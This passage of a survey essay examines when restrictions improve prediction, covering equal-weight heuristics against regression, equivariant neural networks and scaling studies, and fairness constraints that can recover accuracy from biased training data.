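Doubling the noise variance moves the break-even point from 50 cases to 100. A correlation of 0.5 between the cues does the same, because giving one cue too much weight and a similar cue too little then changes the prediction less. Adding cues also favors equal weighting, since regression has to estimate a weight for each one. Tallying does not need the common weight, because only the relative sizes of the weights matter in a paired comparison. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that equal weights can beat regression when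 the error in estimating the weights is larger than the true differences between them.

Portfolio choice has the same problem, because the weights on different funds have to be estimated from noisy past returns. A ban on short sales reduces the effect of that noise, and dividing the money equally uses no past returns. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a test of this "1/N" rule by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), who compared it with 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. Each optimising method used the previous ten years of data to choose a portfolio for the next month, and repeated this every month to the end of the data.

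Of the 15 methods, 1/N came first on certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the risky one. It came second on turnover, the amount of trading required, and fifth on the Sharpe ratio, which compares return with volatility. None of the four methods ahead of it on the Sharpe ratio was consistently better. Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for the theory of optimal portfolios, used 1/N for his own retirement savings.

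Ten years is very little data for estimating a fund's average return. If a fund's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their average over 120 months has a standard error of 0.46 points, or about 5.5 points a year. A true difference of 2 points a year between two funds would be too small to detect reliably. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points a month would take 2,500 months of data, or more than 200 years.

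### Ecological rationality

Gigerenzer and Brighton use the term "ecological rationality" for the study of which environments suit which heuristics. In their view, no heuristic is good or bad in itself, because its success depends on the structure of the environment. They use variance to explain why heuristics often succeed.

Almost any flexible method can reproduce whatever pattern of answers take-the-best gives, so if take-the-best predicts better, it must be because it has less variance, not less bias. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this by comparing it with a "greedy" version that, when ordering the cues, allows for changes in a cue's validity once earlier cues have settled some of the pairs. Both versions choose from the same hypothesis class, the possible orders of the cues, and differ only in how much information they use to choose. The greedy version fits known data better, but take-the-best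 predicted better on the German cities.

They then simulated two environments in which they knew the truth. In the first, every cue was always right when it discriminated, but some cues discriminated more often than others. Take-the-best predicted better than the greedy version there. In the second, the cues were uncorrelated and their weights fell so steeply (8, 4, 2 and 1, for example) that the later cues together could never outweigh an earlier one. A linear formula with such weights always gives the same answers as take-the-best, so take-the-best has no bias in this environment, but it still predicted worse than the greedy version. In both environments the difference came almost entirely from variance.

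The bet can therefore fail even where take-the-best describes the environment perfectly, and it can succeed where the description is wrong. For example, take-the-best orders the German city cues as if they were unrelated, although the correlations between them range from −0.25 to 0.54. Like the ban on short sales, this restriction is false but can improve the result.

Gigerenzer and Brighton expect heuristics to do best when observations are few and noisy, because variance then makes up most of the error. Overlap between cues also seems to matter. *Cognitive success*, a paper on how to justify methods of reasoning, discusses simulations by Rieskamp and Dieckmann in which take-the-best tended to win when cues overlapped heavily and samples were small, while weighting methods tended to win when cues overlapped little. The paper notes exceptions to these patterns.

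### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues agree that heuristics can beat regression, but they argue that discarding information is never the best choice. They start from the bell-curve prior behind ridge regression.

Their "half-ridge" model adds one more belief, that we know the direction of each cue. A higher place in the league table, for example, makes a team more likely to win, if it has any effect. The prior for each weight is then half a bell curve, with all the values of the wrong sign cut off. Let η be the standard deviation of the full bell curve. As η shrinks toward zero, the prior overwhelms the data, and the estimate of every weight approaches the average of its half bell curve:

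η√(2/π), or about 0.8η

All the weights become tiny and equal. Only their relative sizes matter in a paired comparison, so the model gives the same answers as tallying. Ordinary ridge regression would not, because it doesn't use the known directions of the cues. A very strong penalty leaves each of its weights proportional to that cue's association with the outcome, so the weights stay unequal. At the other extreme, when η is very large, the half-ridge model becomes a regression that has to give every weight the right sign.

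A second model leads to take-the-best. Its prior suppresses only the information about how the cues overlap. With no prior, the model is ordinary regression. With an infinitely strong prior, each cue gets the weight it would have in a regression on that cue alone, which is 2v − 1 for a cue of validity v, so a validity of 0.75 gives a weight of 0.5. If the decision then follows the discriminating cue with the largest weight, the model is take-the-best. If the model counts the cues on each side instead, it is a form of tallying that learns the cue directions from the data. Parpart and colleagues concede that this model is artificial, because it predicts several copies of the same outcome.

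They ran both models on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, training on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and averaging over 1,000 random splits. With the half-ridge model, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best in every data set and at every training size. Tallying did worse than even the regression at the other end of the scale when that regression was also given the directions of the cues.

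When the methods had to learn the cue directions from 10 or 20 comparisons, the heuristics regained their advantage over regression. Tallying beat regression in 11 of the 20 data sets, and take-the-best did so in 18. An intermediate prior again did better than either extreme. Much of tallying's success against ordinary regression therefore seems to come from regression giving some cues the wrong sign.

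More training data can also reverse the result. On the house prices, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100. This looks inconsistent with Brighton and Gigerenzer's results for the same houses, but their study used different competing methods and split the data differently. Parpart and colleagues drew comparisons at random, so with 100 of the 231 possible pairs used for training, practically every house in the test had already appeared in training. In their main simulations, they also tried setting aside whole objects, which slightly increased the heuristics' advantage over regression but barely changed which prior performed best.

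These results count against heuristics as the best available method, but not against restriction. The regression that beat tallying had a hard restriction: it could not give any cue the wrong sign. The best model also had a soft restriction, which pulled its weights moderately toward equality. In the two-cue example, such a model would keep part of the estimated difference between the weights. With 20 cases, keeping 29% of that difference reduces the added error to 0.064, compared with 0.07 for equal weights and 0.10 for regression.

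### Knowing which prior to use

The claim that discarding information is never optimal depends on the learner having a correct model and prior. Such a learner cannot expect to do worse by looking at more evidence, because it weighs that evidence correctly.

Brighton and Gigerenzer had questioned that condition six years earlier. They argue that the process that generates the data is often unknown and may be unknowable, so someone who optimises anyway is knowingly optimising the wrong thing. The simulations by Parpart and colleagues do not remove this difficulty. The researchers tried 21 strengths of prior for the half-ridge model and compared their scores on the test comparisons, which a learner facing a real decision does not have. The best strength also varied from one data set to another, and a learner with only ten comparisons has very little data to hold out for choosing it.

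In the two-cue example with 20 cases, a rough idea of the right prior is enough to do better than equal weights. Keeping any share of the estimated difference between the weights up to 57% gives a smaller error. A learner who expects a larger difference might keep 67%, and the added error is then 0.074, slightly worse than with equal weights. The example is a favorable one, with only two cues and known noise, but it suggests that a moderate prior is often a safer choice than an infinitely strong one, even for someone who is unsure how strong it should be.

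Some later work combines the two approaches. *Robust priors for regularized regression* bases a prior for regression on tallying, so the estimates start from equal weights and move away from them as the data require. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, fit a regression to a few selected features and round the weights to whole numbers. Their main example is the decision to release a defendant before trial. A defendant aged 21 to 25 gets 6 points and one aged 31 to 50 gets 2, and one earlier failure to appear in court adds 6. One version of the rule releases everyone below 10.5 points, so a 40-year-old with one missed court date (8 points) is released and a 23-year-old with the same record (12 points) is not.

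This two-feature checklist performed almost exactly as well as a 64-feature random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Jung and colleagues had 165,000 cases, so variance was a much smaller problem than in the 1999 contest, and the simple rule tied instead of winning. They also had to estimate how defendants would have behaved under decisions the judges never made. Results on 22 other data sets were similar.

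Two papers from 2026 look for conditions under which using less information is optimal. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) proves that an agent sufficiently unsure how reliable its evidence is should stop after a limited number of cues, and that under further conditions it makes the same choices as take-the-best. However, the quantity this agent minimises includes an explicit penalty for becoming more committed as cues accumulate, so the theorem is compatible with the claim by Parpart and colleagues, which concerns accuracy alone.

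Bogdan also tested the idea on seven language models by varying how long they reasoned before answering. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points on questions such as one-off forecasts and open-ended dilemmas, but caused no such loss on control questions with definite answers. The evidence was weaker for the two frontier models, and the effect was absent or reversed in the two least capable models. These results relate only loosely to take-the-best, because a step of reasoning is not a separate cue with a known validity.

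Lin and colleagues compare how a linear model and a flexible one that has also learned a curved relationship perform when the environment changes after training. They assume unlimited data, so variance contributes no error. If the curve keeps its shape in the new environment but weakens, the flexible model predicts better only if more than half of the curve's strength remains. If 40% remains, the flexible model is off by 60% of the original curve and the linear model by 40%, so their squared errors are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.16. A model that kept exactly 40% of the curve would beat both, but building one would require knowing in advance how much of the curve would remain.

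## Symmetry and structure built into neural networks

Equal weights can beat regression when there are too few cases to estimate how the cues differ. Neural networks often have millions of training examples, but they also have millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Designers can reduce the number of weights by building facts about the task into the network. The best-known example is the convolutional network, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s.

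### Convolution as a restriction

In a fully connected layer that turns a 32 by 32 grayscale image into another of the same size, each output pixel is a weighted sum of all 1,024 input pixels, with its own set of weights. The layer therefore has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. A convolutional layer with a 3 by 3 filter has 9, because each output pixel depends only on the input pixel in the same place and its eight neighbors, and the layer uses the same nine weights for every output pixel.

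Connecting each output only to neighboring inputs reduces the number of weights from about a million to about 9,000, and sharing the weights across positions reduces it to nine. Both are hard restrictions, because a convolution cannot compute most of the functions that a full layer can. Every convolution is equivalent to a full layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat the same nine values.

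The restriction helps if the same small patterns matter all over the picture. A filter that has learned to detect a vertical edge in one corner also detects it in the middle, without any examples from the middle. A fully connected layer has to learn to detect edges separately at each position. But in passport photos the eyes are always in roughly the same place, and a layer that treats all positions alike does not use that regularity.

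Because the filter is the same everywhere, shifting an image and then filtering it gives the same result as filtering it and then shifting it, except near the edges. This property is an example of equivariance. A function f is equivariant to a set of transformations if, for every transformation g in the set and every input x,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

If the output does not change, so that f(g·x) = f(x), the function is invariant. A program that outlines a cat should be equivariant to shifts, because the outline should move with the cat, while a program that only reports whether there is a cat should be invariant to them.

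### Vision transformers

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google tried recognising images with much less built-in structure. They cut each image into square patches and fed them to a transformer, a type of network designed for language, as if the patches were words. The network can combine information from all the patches from the first layer on, and it starts with no information about which patches are next to each other.

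Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared these vision transformers with ResNets, a standard convolutional design. With 9 million training images, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute, but with 90 million or more it did better. After training on all 303 million images, a large transformer scored 87.76% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 87.54% for the best ResNet, and took about 7% as much computing time to train. In a more controlled comparison, transformers matched ResNets with a quarter to half of the compute. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

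The trained transformers had learned some of what a convolution builds in. Their position embeddings were more similar for patches that were closer together, and reflected the rows and columns of the image. But even in the first layers, some attention heads combined information from most of the image, which a small filter cannot do. This suggests that looking only at neighbors is a useful approximation for images that doesn't always hold.

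The number of images at which transformers overtook ResNets also depended on how the networks were trained. Dosovitskiy and colleagues deliberately added no extra regularisation for the smaller training sets, although they found strong regularisation essential when training transformers on ImageNet alone. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), Touvron and colleagues soon disputed the claim that transformers need enormous training sets, and later work found that ResNets trained with modern methods are about as accurate as transformers.

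### Rotations of molecules

Some symmetries in physics are exact. If a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Calculating these forces with quantum mechanics is slow, so researchers train networks, known as interatomic potentials, to predict the results.

In *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*, Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2021) describe NequIP, a network whose internal quantities include vectors that rotate with the molecule. They trained it on 133 structures of water and ice and compared it with DeepMD, an earlier network trained on 133,500. One version of NequIP had less than half of DeepMD's force errors on all four parts of the data, but its energy errors were between 1.7 and 16 times as large. Each structure supplies only one energy but three force components for every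 atom, so 133 structures contain much less information about energy than about forces.

Batzner and colleagues also trained a version of NequIP that used only quantities unaffected by rotation, such as the distances between atoms. Its force errors were larger than the full network's at every training size from 10 to 1,000 water structures, and about five times as large on aspirin. This is good evidence for using vectors, but it does not show that a symmetric network beats an unrestricted one, because both versions respect the symmetry. The distance-only version is the more restricted of the two, since it cannot represent directions, so among networks that all obeyed the true symmetry, the more flexible ones predicted better.

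AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them, has less geometry built in than its predecessor. AlphaFold 2 described a protein by the position and orientation of each amino acid and the angles of its side chains. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced this with a module that predicts raw atomic coordinates and has no built-in rotational symmetry. They randomly rotated and shifted the structures during training so that the network could learn the symmetry from examples.

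Their reasons were that removing most of the complexity of this part of AlphaFold 2 had reduced its accuracy only modestly, and that descriptions designed for amino acids were awkward for other kinds of molecules. A review, *How the technologies behind self-driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL-E2 are changing structural biology* (2024), remarks that the new module drops almost everything people had believed made AlphaFold 2 successful.

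AlphaFold 3 predicted the structures of proteins and their complexes more accurately than the earlier system. This shows that high accuracy is possible without the built-in symmetry, but the gain can't be credited to dropping it because many other parts changed at the same time. AlphaFold 3 still made mistakes that a chemist would rule out. On a benchmark of small molecules bound to proteins, 4.4% of its predictions had the wrong chirality, meaning they contained a mirror image of the correct arrangement of atoms.

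### Savings in data and savings in compute

A restriction can reduce the number of examples a network needs or the amount of computation needed to train it. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects on a task with an exact symmetry. The network is given the positions of simulated objects at two moments as they fall and collide, and must predict their positions at the next moment. The paper compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. Even the standard transformer had some built-in structure, because it could only predict rigid motion for each object, and this restriction substantially improved its predictions.

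To measure how much equivariance reduces the need for data, they fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct examples. The equivariant transformer did better, especially with few examples. But the standard transformer caught up on small training sets if it saw the examples in new random positions on each of thousands of passes. AlphaFold 3 also learned about rotations through this method, known as data augmentation.

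Augmentation did not produce the savings in compute. When fresh examples were practically unlimited, it made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still had about half the error of the standard one at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. If C is the number of operations, the fitted errors are

standard transformer: 1.03/C^0.268

equivariant transformer: 0.14/C^0.236

On the first curve, halving the error takes about 13 times as much compute, so building in the symmetry helps roughly as much as a 13-fold increase in compute. However, this estimate is based on idealised operations, and two networks with the same operation count could differ tenfold in actual training time. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, so much of the saving could disappear without better software.

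The standard transformer also has a slightly better exponent. If both curves continued unchanged, they would meet at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget in the study. The uncertainty is large enough that the true exponents could be equal, in which case the curves would never meet.

In a later study, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found an advantage that grows with scale. They trained four kinds of interatomic potential on up to 34 million molecular structures. Each potential's error again fell as a power of compute, but the exponents differed greatly.

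| Network | Built-in treatment of rotation | Exponent | Error removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | none | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | vectors | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | vectors and more detailed directional features | 0.40 | 60% |

The networks ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware, so slower calculations did not cancel the advantage. When they trained networks on 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation kept the plain network from overfitting, but eSEN's lead over it kept growing with compute.

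Differences other than symmetry may explain part of the gap between these four networks. For example, the plain network got worse as it got deeper, while the symmetric ones improved. Comparing versions of eSEN is cleaner, and its exponent also improved when it was allowed more detailed directional features. As with NequIP, the gain came from more flexibility within a true symmetry.

### The bitter lesson

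The computer scientist Richard Sutton would not have expected built-in symmetry to help more at larger scales. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods based on human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but it tends to complicate the method and make it harder to benefit from more compute. Sutton includes symmetries among the things researchers should leave for machines to discover.

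The same essay credits convolution and certain invariances for the success of modern vision networks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people had designed these features, and that making a network learn them would take many orders of magnitude more compute. The vision transformer, published the following year, is evidence against that estimate, since it needed less compute than ResNets. But it still had some of a convolution's weight sharing built in, because it applied the same weights to every patch of an image, though it did not restrict connections to neighboring patches.

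Vision transformers and AlphaFold 3 support the bitter lesson, and the two scaling studies count against it. One likely reason for the difference is that rotational symmetry is exact in physics, while neighboring pixels are usually, but not always, important. Another is that eSEN's designers built in the symmetry using calculations that scale well, so the restriction did not make it harder to use more compute.

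Sutton's claim is about the long run, though, and these studies are small by the field's standards. The largest runs by Brehmer and colleagues used about a millionth of the compute of the largest language models of 2024. Their results show that building in a symmetry can still help when data are plentiful, but not that it always will.

### Preferring a symmetry without requiring it

Wilson prefers soft restrictions to hard ones, and applies the idea to convolution too. In the 32 by 32 example, one could keep all the weights of the full layer but penalise the weights that a convolution lacks and any differences between the weights that it would share.

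Part of the case for this is a bound that depends on how strongly the learner prefers a rule, not on how many rules there are. Give each rule h a prior weight P(h), so that the weights add up to 1. For errors measured between 0 and 1 on n examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

true risk of h ≤ sample error of h + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

With 1,000 equally weighted rules, 1,000 examples, and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.070. With a million equally weighted rules, it rises to 0.092. But if the original 1,000 rules share half the weight and the added rules share the other half, it is only 0.073 for the original rules. Adding rules therefore increases the square root very little if the best rule is among the original, more heavily weighted ones.

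One of Wilson's examples is residual pathway priors, a method Wilson and two colleagues published in 2021 that replaces a built-in symmetry with a preference for it, so the network favors the symmetry but isn't required to obey it. On molecules, where rotational symmetry is exact, a network with this preference often predicted as well as one with the symmetry built in, and it needed very little data to become almost perfectly symmetric. When the symmetry was only approximate or absent, it did much better than the strictly symmetric network.

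Ngo and Ravanbakhsh got a less encouraging result with a different soft restriction. They trained their plain network on five randomly rotated copies of each structure as well as the original. This made its error fall slightly faster as data increased, but not as compute increased, and each structure took six times as much computation to process. The bound limits a rule's error, not the computation needed to find the rule, so this result does not contradict it. The result does count against the broader view that hard restrictions are unnecessary, though they tested only one simple penalty and others may work better. Research on adjustable symmetry continues, for example in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026).

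### When the built-in symmetry is false

The value of a restriction depends on whether it is true, as a simple example shows. Suppose a learner has to estimate one quantity for an object and the same quantity for its mirror image, from n measurements of each with noise of variance 1. Averaging the two sets separately gives an expected squared error of 1/n for each estimate. If the learner assumes that the two quantities are equal, it can average all 2n measurements, which halves the error when the assumption is true. The learner then needs half as much data for the same accuracy, for any n, but the absolute reduction in error, 1/(2n), shrinks toward zero as n grows.

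If the quantities actually differ by 0.2, the shared average adds 0.01 to each squared error no matter how many measurements there are, just as equal weights did in the two-cue example. The last column of the table is for a soft restriction that keeps the best possible fraction of the measured difference.

| Measurements of each | Separate averages | Shared average, quantities equal | Shared average, quantities differ by 0.2 | Soft restriction, quantities differ by 0.2 |
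|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.058 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 | 0.0010 |

Even the false assumption helps with 10 measurements, but with 1,000 it makes the error about ten times as large. Similarly, the ResNets in the 2020 comparison did better than the transformers with fewer images but leveled off sooner. Brehmer and colleagues found a constant factor of two, which resembles the column where the assumption is true, although they measured compute rather than data.

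A restriction can also stop a network from learning something that is true of its training data but not of later problems. *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) compares two versions of a network that learns to draw samples from probability distributions. One is equivariant to scale, so if the distribution is stretched, the samples stretch by the same factor. The equivariant version did somewhat worse on the family of problems used in training but generalised better to altered problems. This is probably because the unrestricted version had learned the typical scale of the training problems, which helped its performance within that family but hurt it outside.

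## Fairness constraints when the training data are biased

A fairness constraint requires a model to treat groups of people equally in some respect, much as a built-in symmetry requires a network to treat an object and its rotated copy alike. For example, a bank's software might have to approve creditworthy men and women at the same rate. People usually adopt such constraints because they value equal treatment, and they expect them to reduce accuracy. According to *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024), most researchers regard this trade-off as close to universal, and it is steeper when group membership is more strongly correlated with the outcome.

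*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved that a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate if its training data are biased against one group.

### A worked example

Two constraints matter most here. Equal opportunity requires the same true-positive rate in both groups, so the classifier must accept the same share of each group's positive cases:

P(accept | positive, group A) = P(accept | positive, group B)

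Demographic parity requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group as a whole, however many positive cases each contains:

P(accept | group A) = P(accept | group B)

Suppose a firm trains a classifier to identify suitable job applicants, with 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 in group B. Half of each group have promising files, and 80% of them are suitable. In the other half, 20% are suitable. What makes a file promising may differ between the groups, so the firm cannot apply what it learns from A to B. The best possible classifier accepts the promising half of each group and misclassifies 20% of applicants.

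Now suppose only a fifth of B's suitable applicants appear in the training data, perhaps because the rest found jobs elsewhere. B's promising half contains 200 suitable people and 50 unsuitable ones, but the data include only 40 of the suitable people and all 50 of the unsuitable ones. The observed share of suitable people is therefore 40 out of 90, or 44%, and a learner that minimises its errors on these data rejects everyone in group B.

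Equal opportunity rules that classifier out. A classifier that accepts none of B's suitable applicants must also accept none of A's, and rejecting A's promising half adds 300 errors in A to avoid 10 in B. The best classifier satisfies the constraint even on the biased data. It accepts 80% of the suitable applicants in each group, 400 of 500 in A and 40 of the 50 who remain in B. Suitable people were equally likely to be missing from either half of B, so the acceptance rate among those who remain is unchanged.

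The table shows what the learner returns under each constraint.

| Constraint | Applicants accepted | Errors on the biased data | Errors in the true population |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Promising half of A, nobody from B | 250 of 1,300 (19.2%) | 450 of 1,500 (30.0%) |
| Equal opportunity | Promising half of both | 260 of 1,300 (20.0%) | 300 of 1,500 (20.0%) |
| Demographic parity | Promising half of both, and 29% of B's other half | 314 of 1,300 (24.2%) | 343 of 1,500 (22.9%) |

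Equal opportunity raises the accuracy of these classifiers by 10 percentage points in the true population, but testing them on more data from the same source as the training data would show a drop of 0.8 points.

Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, so none of this gain comes from lower variance. The constraint corrects a systematic error, and it can do so because it is true of the best classifier. (The ban on short sales, by contrast, was a false restriction that helped by shrinkage.)

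### What the theorem requires

Let r be the share of the population in group B, η the error rate of the best classifier, and β the share of B's positive cases that reach the data. If missing positives are the only problem, equal opportunity restores the best classifier as long as

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

The left side compares accepting the promising people in both groups with rejecting everyone. In the example, accepting a promising person from A avoids 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 errors on average, while accepting one from B appears to add 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 errors. The condition therefore holds as long as B makes up less than about 94% of the population. In general, A has to be large enough to outweigh the bad data on B.

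The full theorem also covers positives mislabelled as negative and negatives missing from the data. It adds a second inequality, which rules out accepting everyone. Both inequalities hold however severe the bias is, provided that B is at most a third of the population and the best classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time.

The other assumptions are strong. The best classifier must accept the same share of both groups and have the same error rate in both, with its errors spread evenly, so the two groups must contain equal shares of positive cases. Blum and Stangl admit that this may be unrealistic in some settings, but they point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest them at very different rates. Group A's data must also be accurate, and the bias in group B's data can depend only on whether a person is a positive case. If B's most visibly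 qualified people were the most likely to be missing from the data, the best classifier would no longer satisfy equal opportunity on those data, and the constraint would exclude it.

The damage occurs because the data lose a larger share of B's positives than of its negatives. If the data included only a fifth of B's members, regardless of label, 80% of B's promising half would still appear suitable. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments consistent with this. Changing positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group made true-positive rates much more unequal than did leaving members of that group out of the training data.

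### Constraints that fail

Demographic parity does not restore the best classifier when positive examples are missing from the data. Promising applicants make up half of group A but only 90 of the 300 people left in the data for group B, so the learner has to accept unpromising people from B to accept equal shares of both groups. In this example, the constraint still lowers the error rate in the true population from 30% to 22.9%.

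Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also requires equal false-positive rates. It works if positives are missing from the data, but not if they are mislabelled as negative. When the best classifier accepts a suitable applicant from B who was wrongly marked as unsuitable, this counts as a false positive. B then appears to have a higher false-positive rate than A, so the constraint rules out the best classifier.

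Blum and Stangl also consider reweighting, which counts B's remaining positives more heavily until they make up the same share of B as positives do of A. This works for either kind of bias alone, but it can fail when both are present. Suppose a quarter of B is suitable, but half of the suitable people are labeled unsuitable and two thirds of the unsuitable people are missing from the data. The data then still show a quarter of B as suitable, the same share as in A, so reweighting changes nothing.

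Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity for mislabelled data, but this seems to be a mistake. Mislabelling removes nobody from the data, so the best classifier still accepts equal shares of both groups. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) gives conditions under which demographic parity restores the best classifier. If mislabelling is the only bias, these conditions become the same as those for equal opportunity. A simulation of bank lending in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also supports demographic parity. When the recorded repayments were a skewed measure of real creditworthiness, the only remedies that worked were leaving gender out of the model and enforcing demographic parity after training.

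Sharma and Deshpande also relax several of the original assumptions. The best classifier's error rate may vary from person to person, as long as it stays below a cap that is less than one half. The result also holds for any data distribution if the classifier may decline to judge uncertain cases, and for any hypothesis class if the best classifier in it is fair and would remain the best if the data were slightly distorted. However, they find that recovery can become impossible if the bias compounds over many rounds of data collection.

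Choosing a constraint therefore requires a view about how the data became biased. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) distinguish label bias from selection bias. Their example of label bias is an American healthcare algorithm that used past spending as a proxy for medical need. It underestimated how sick black patients were because the health system had spent less on them than on other patients with the same needs. Their example of selection bias is a fraud detector that the Dutch tax authority trained on data that relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have reported foreigners more readily. Favier and colleagues work out how each kind of bias would affect the data under different ideas of fairness, so an analyst can check whether an assumption about the bias is at least consistent with the data. They also show that minimising a fairness measure does not always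 lead to the fairest result.

### When the data are accurate

If the data are accurate and plentiful, the learner optimises the score that matters, and a constraint can only remove options. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) applies this to decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial. Let p be the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c the cost of detention, measured in crimes prevented. Detaining that person is worth p − c, so the best rule detains everyone whose p is above c, regardless of group.

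When risk is distributed differently in two groups, a single threshold generally produces unequal detention rates and unequal false-positive rates. Equalising either rate requires a different threshold for each group. The rule might then release someone with a 40% risk and detain someone with a 20% risk, which adds 0.2 expected violent crimes each time.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to estimate how three fairness constraints would affect violent crime by released defendants. Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants. The single threshold detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The table shows the estimated effect of each constraint.

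| Constraint | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% |

These figures treat arrest records as a correct measure of risk, but heavier policing of minority neighborhoods could lead to more arrests of black people than of white people who commit the same crimes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues raise this problem but consider it less serious for violent crime, because the racial distribution of people arrested for violent offenses is in line with what victims report. If the records were biased anyway, the study would probably overstate the harm done by the constraints.

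### Testing with the biased labels and with better ones

Researchers can rarely tell how much of a measured loss of accuracy comes from biased test data, because they seldom have a second, better set of labels. An early solution, used by Wick and colleagues in 2019, was to construct a fair dataset, add bias to it, and train models on the biased version. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) reports that fairness and accuracy rose together when they scored these models on the fair labels.

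Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024, *ABCFair*) repeated the comparison with real data on 856 students. One set of labels recorded whether each student succeeded in school. The other recorded guesses about this by people who had seen some facts about each student. Defrance and colleagues trained neural networks on the guesses, using various methods to reduce disparities by sex and parents' education.

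As the networks became fairer, they became less accurate when scored against other guesses but more accurate when scored against the students' actual results. The ranking of the methods also reversed, so the methods that seemed to offer the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. A developer with only the guesses would have chosen the wrong method and the wrong amount of fairness.

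The dataset is small, and the actual results may also be biased. The guesses were also an unusually clear case of labels that a better measure could correct. Most datasets have only one set of labels, and the constraint would not necessarily perform better if it were judged against more accurate ones. In Broward County, for example, a perfect record of violent crime might still show that the constraint leads to worse decisions.

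### The size of the trade-off in practice

Even when a constraint does reduce measured accuracy, the loss can be very small. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programs that could help or inspect only a limited number of cases:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
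- safety inspections of apartment buildings and other multi-unit housing in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- advice for 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their target on a crowdfunding site (a hypothetical program based on public data)

For each program, they ranked the cases by predicted risk and selected those ranked highest. Before any adjustment, the true-positive rate was between 50% and 250% higher for the favored group than for the other. They then set a separate cutoff for each group to equalise these rates (a criterion called equal opportunity), while keeping the total number selected the same. On later data, this greatly reduced the disparities and changed the share of selected cases that were truly positive by no more than one percentage point, or five people on a list of 500.

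They suggest that short lists are part of the reason. Near the top of a ranking, cases just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally likely to be positive, so swapping some of them barely changes how many of the selected cases are positive. They expect larger losses of accuracy where a program reaches further down the list, or where the model predicts much less well for one group. The Broward County rules reached well down the list, detaining 30% of defendants, but that study also used different constraints, so the two are hard to compare directly.

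Rodolfa and colleagues scored their models on recorded outcomes such as jail bookings and housing violations. If those records are biased in the way Blum and Stangl describe, the models' performance could have improved even though the measured change was about zero.

The loss of performance also depends on the method. In a separate test, Defrance and colleagues used census data to predict who had public health insurance. One method cut the disparity between groups by more than half with no loss of performance. Another, designed for yes-or-no decisions, lost about ten points when they scored it on its predicted probabilities.

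Fairness and accuracy can also improve together without a constraint. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied property tax assessments using 26 million home sales in 95% of US counties. Assessors who know little about a house tend to value it near the local average, so owners of cheap houses pay too much tax and owners of expensive ones pay too little. In simulated assessments, adding more facts about each property usually improved accuracy, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Sale prices provide a better test than most records because they come from the market, not the assessors. But the models improved because they had more information, so the study is evidence against a universal trade-off but doesn't show that a fairness constraint raises accuracy.

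## Keeping a model close to its starting point during RLHF

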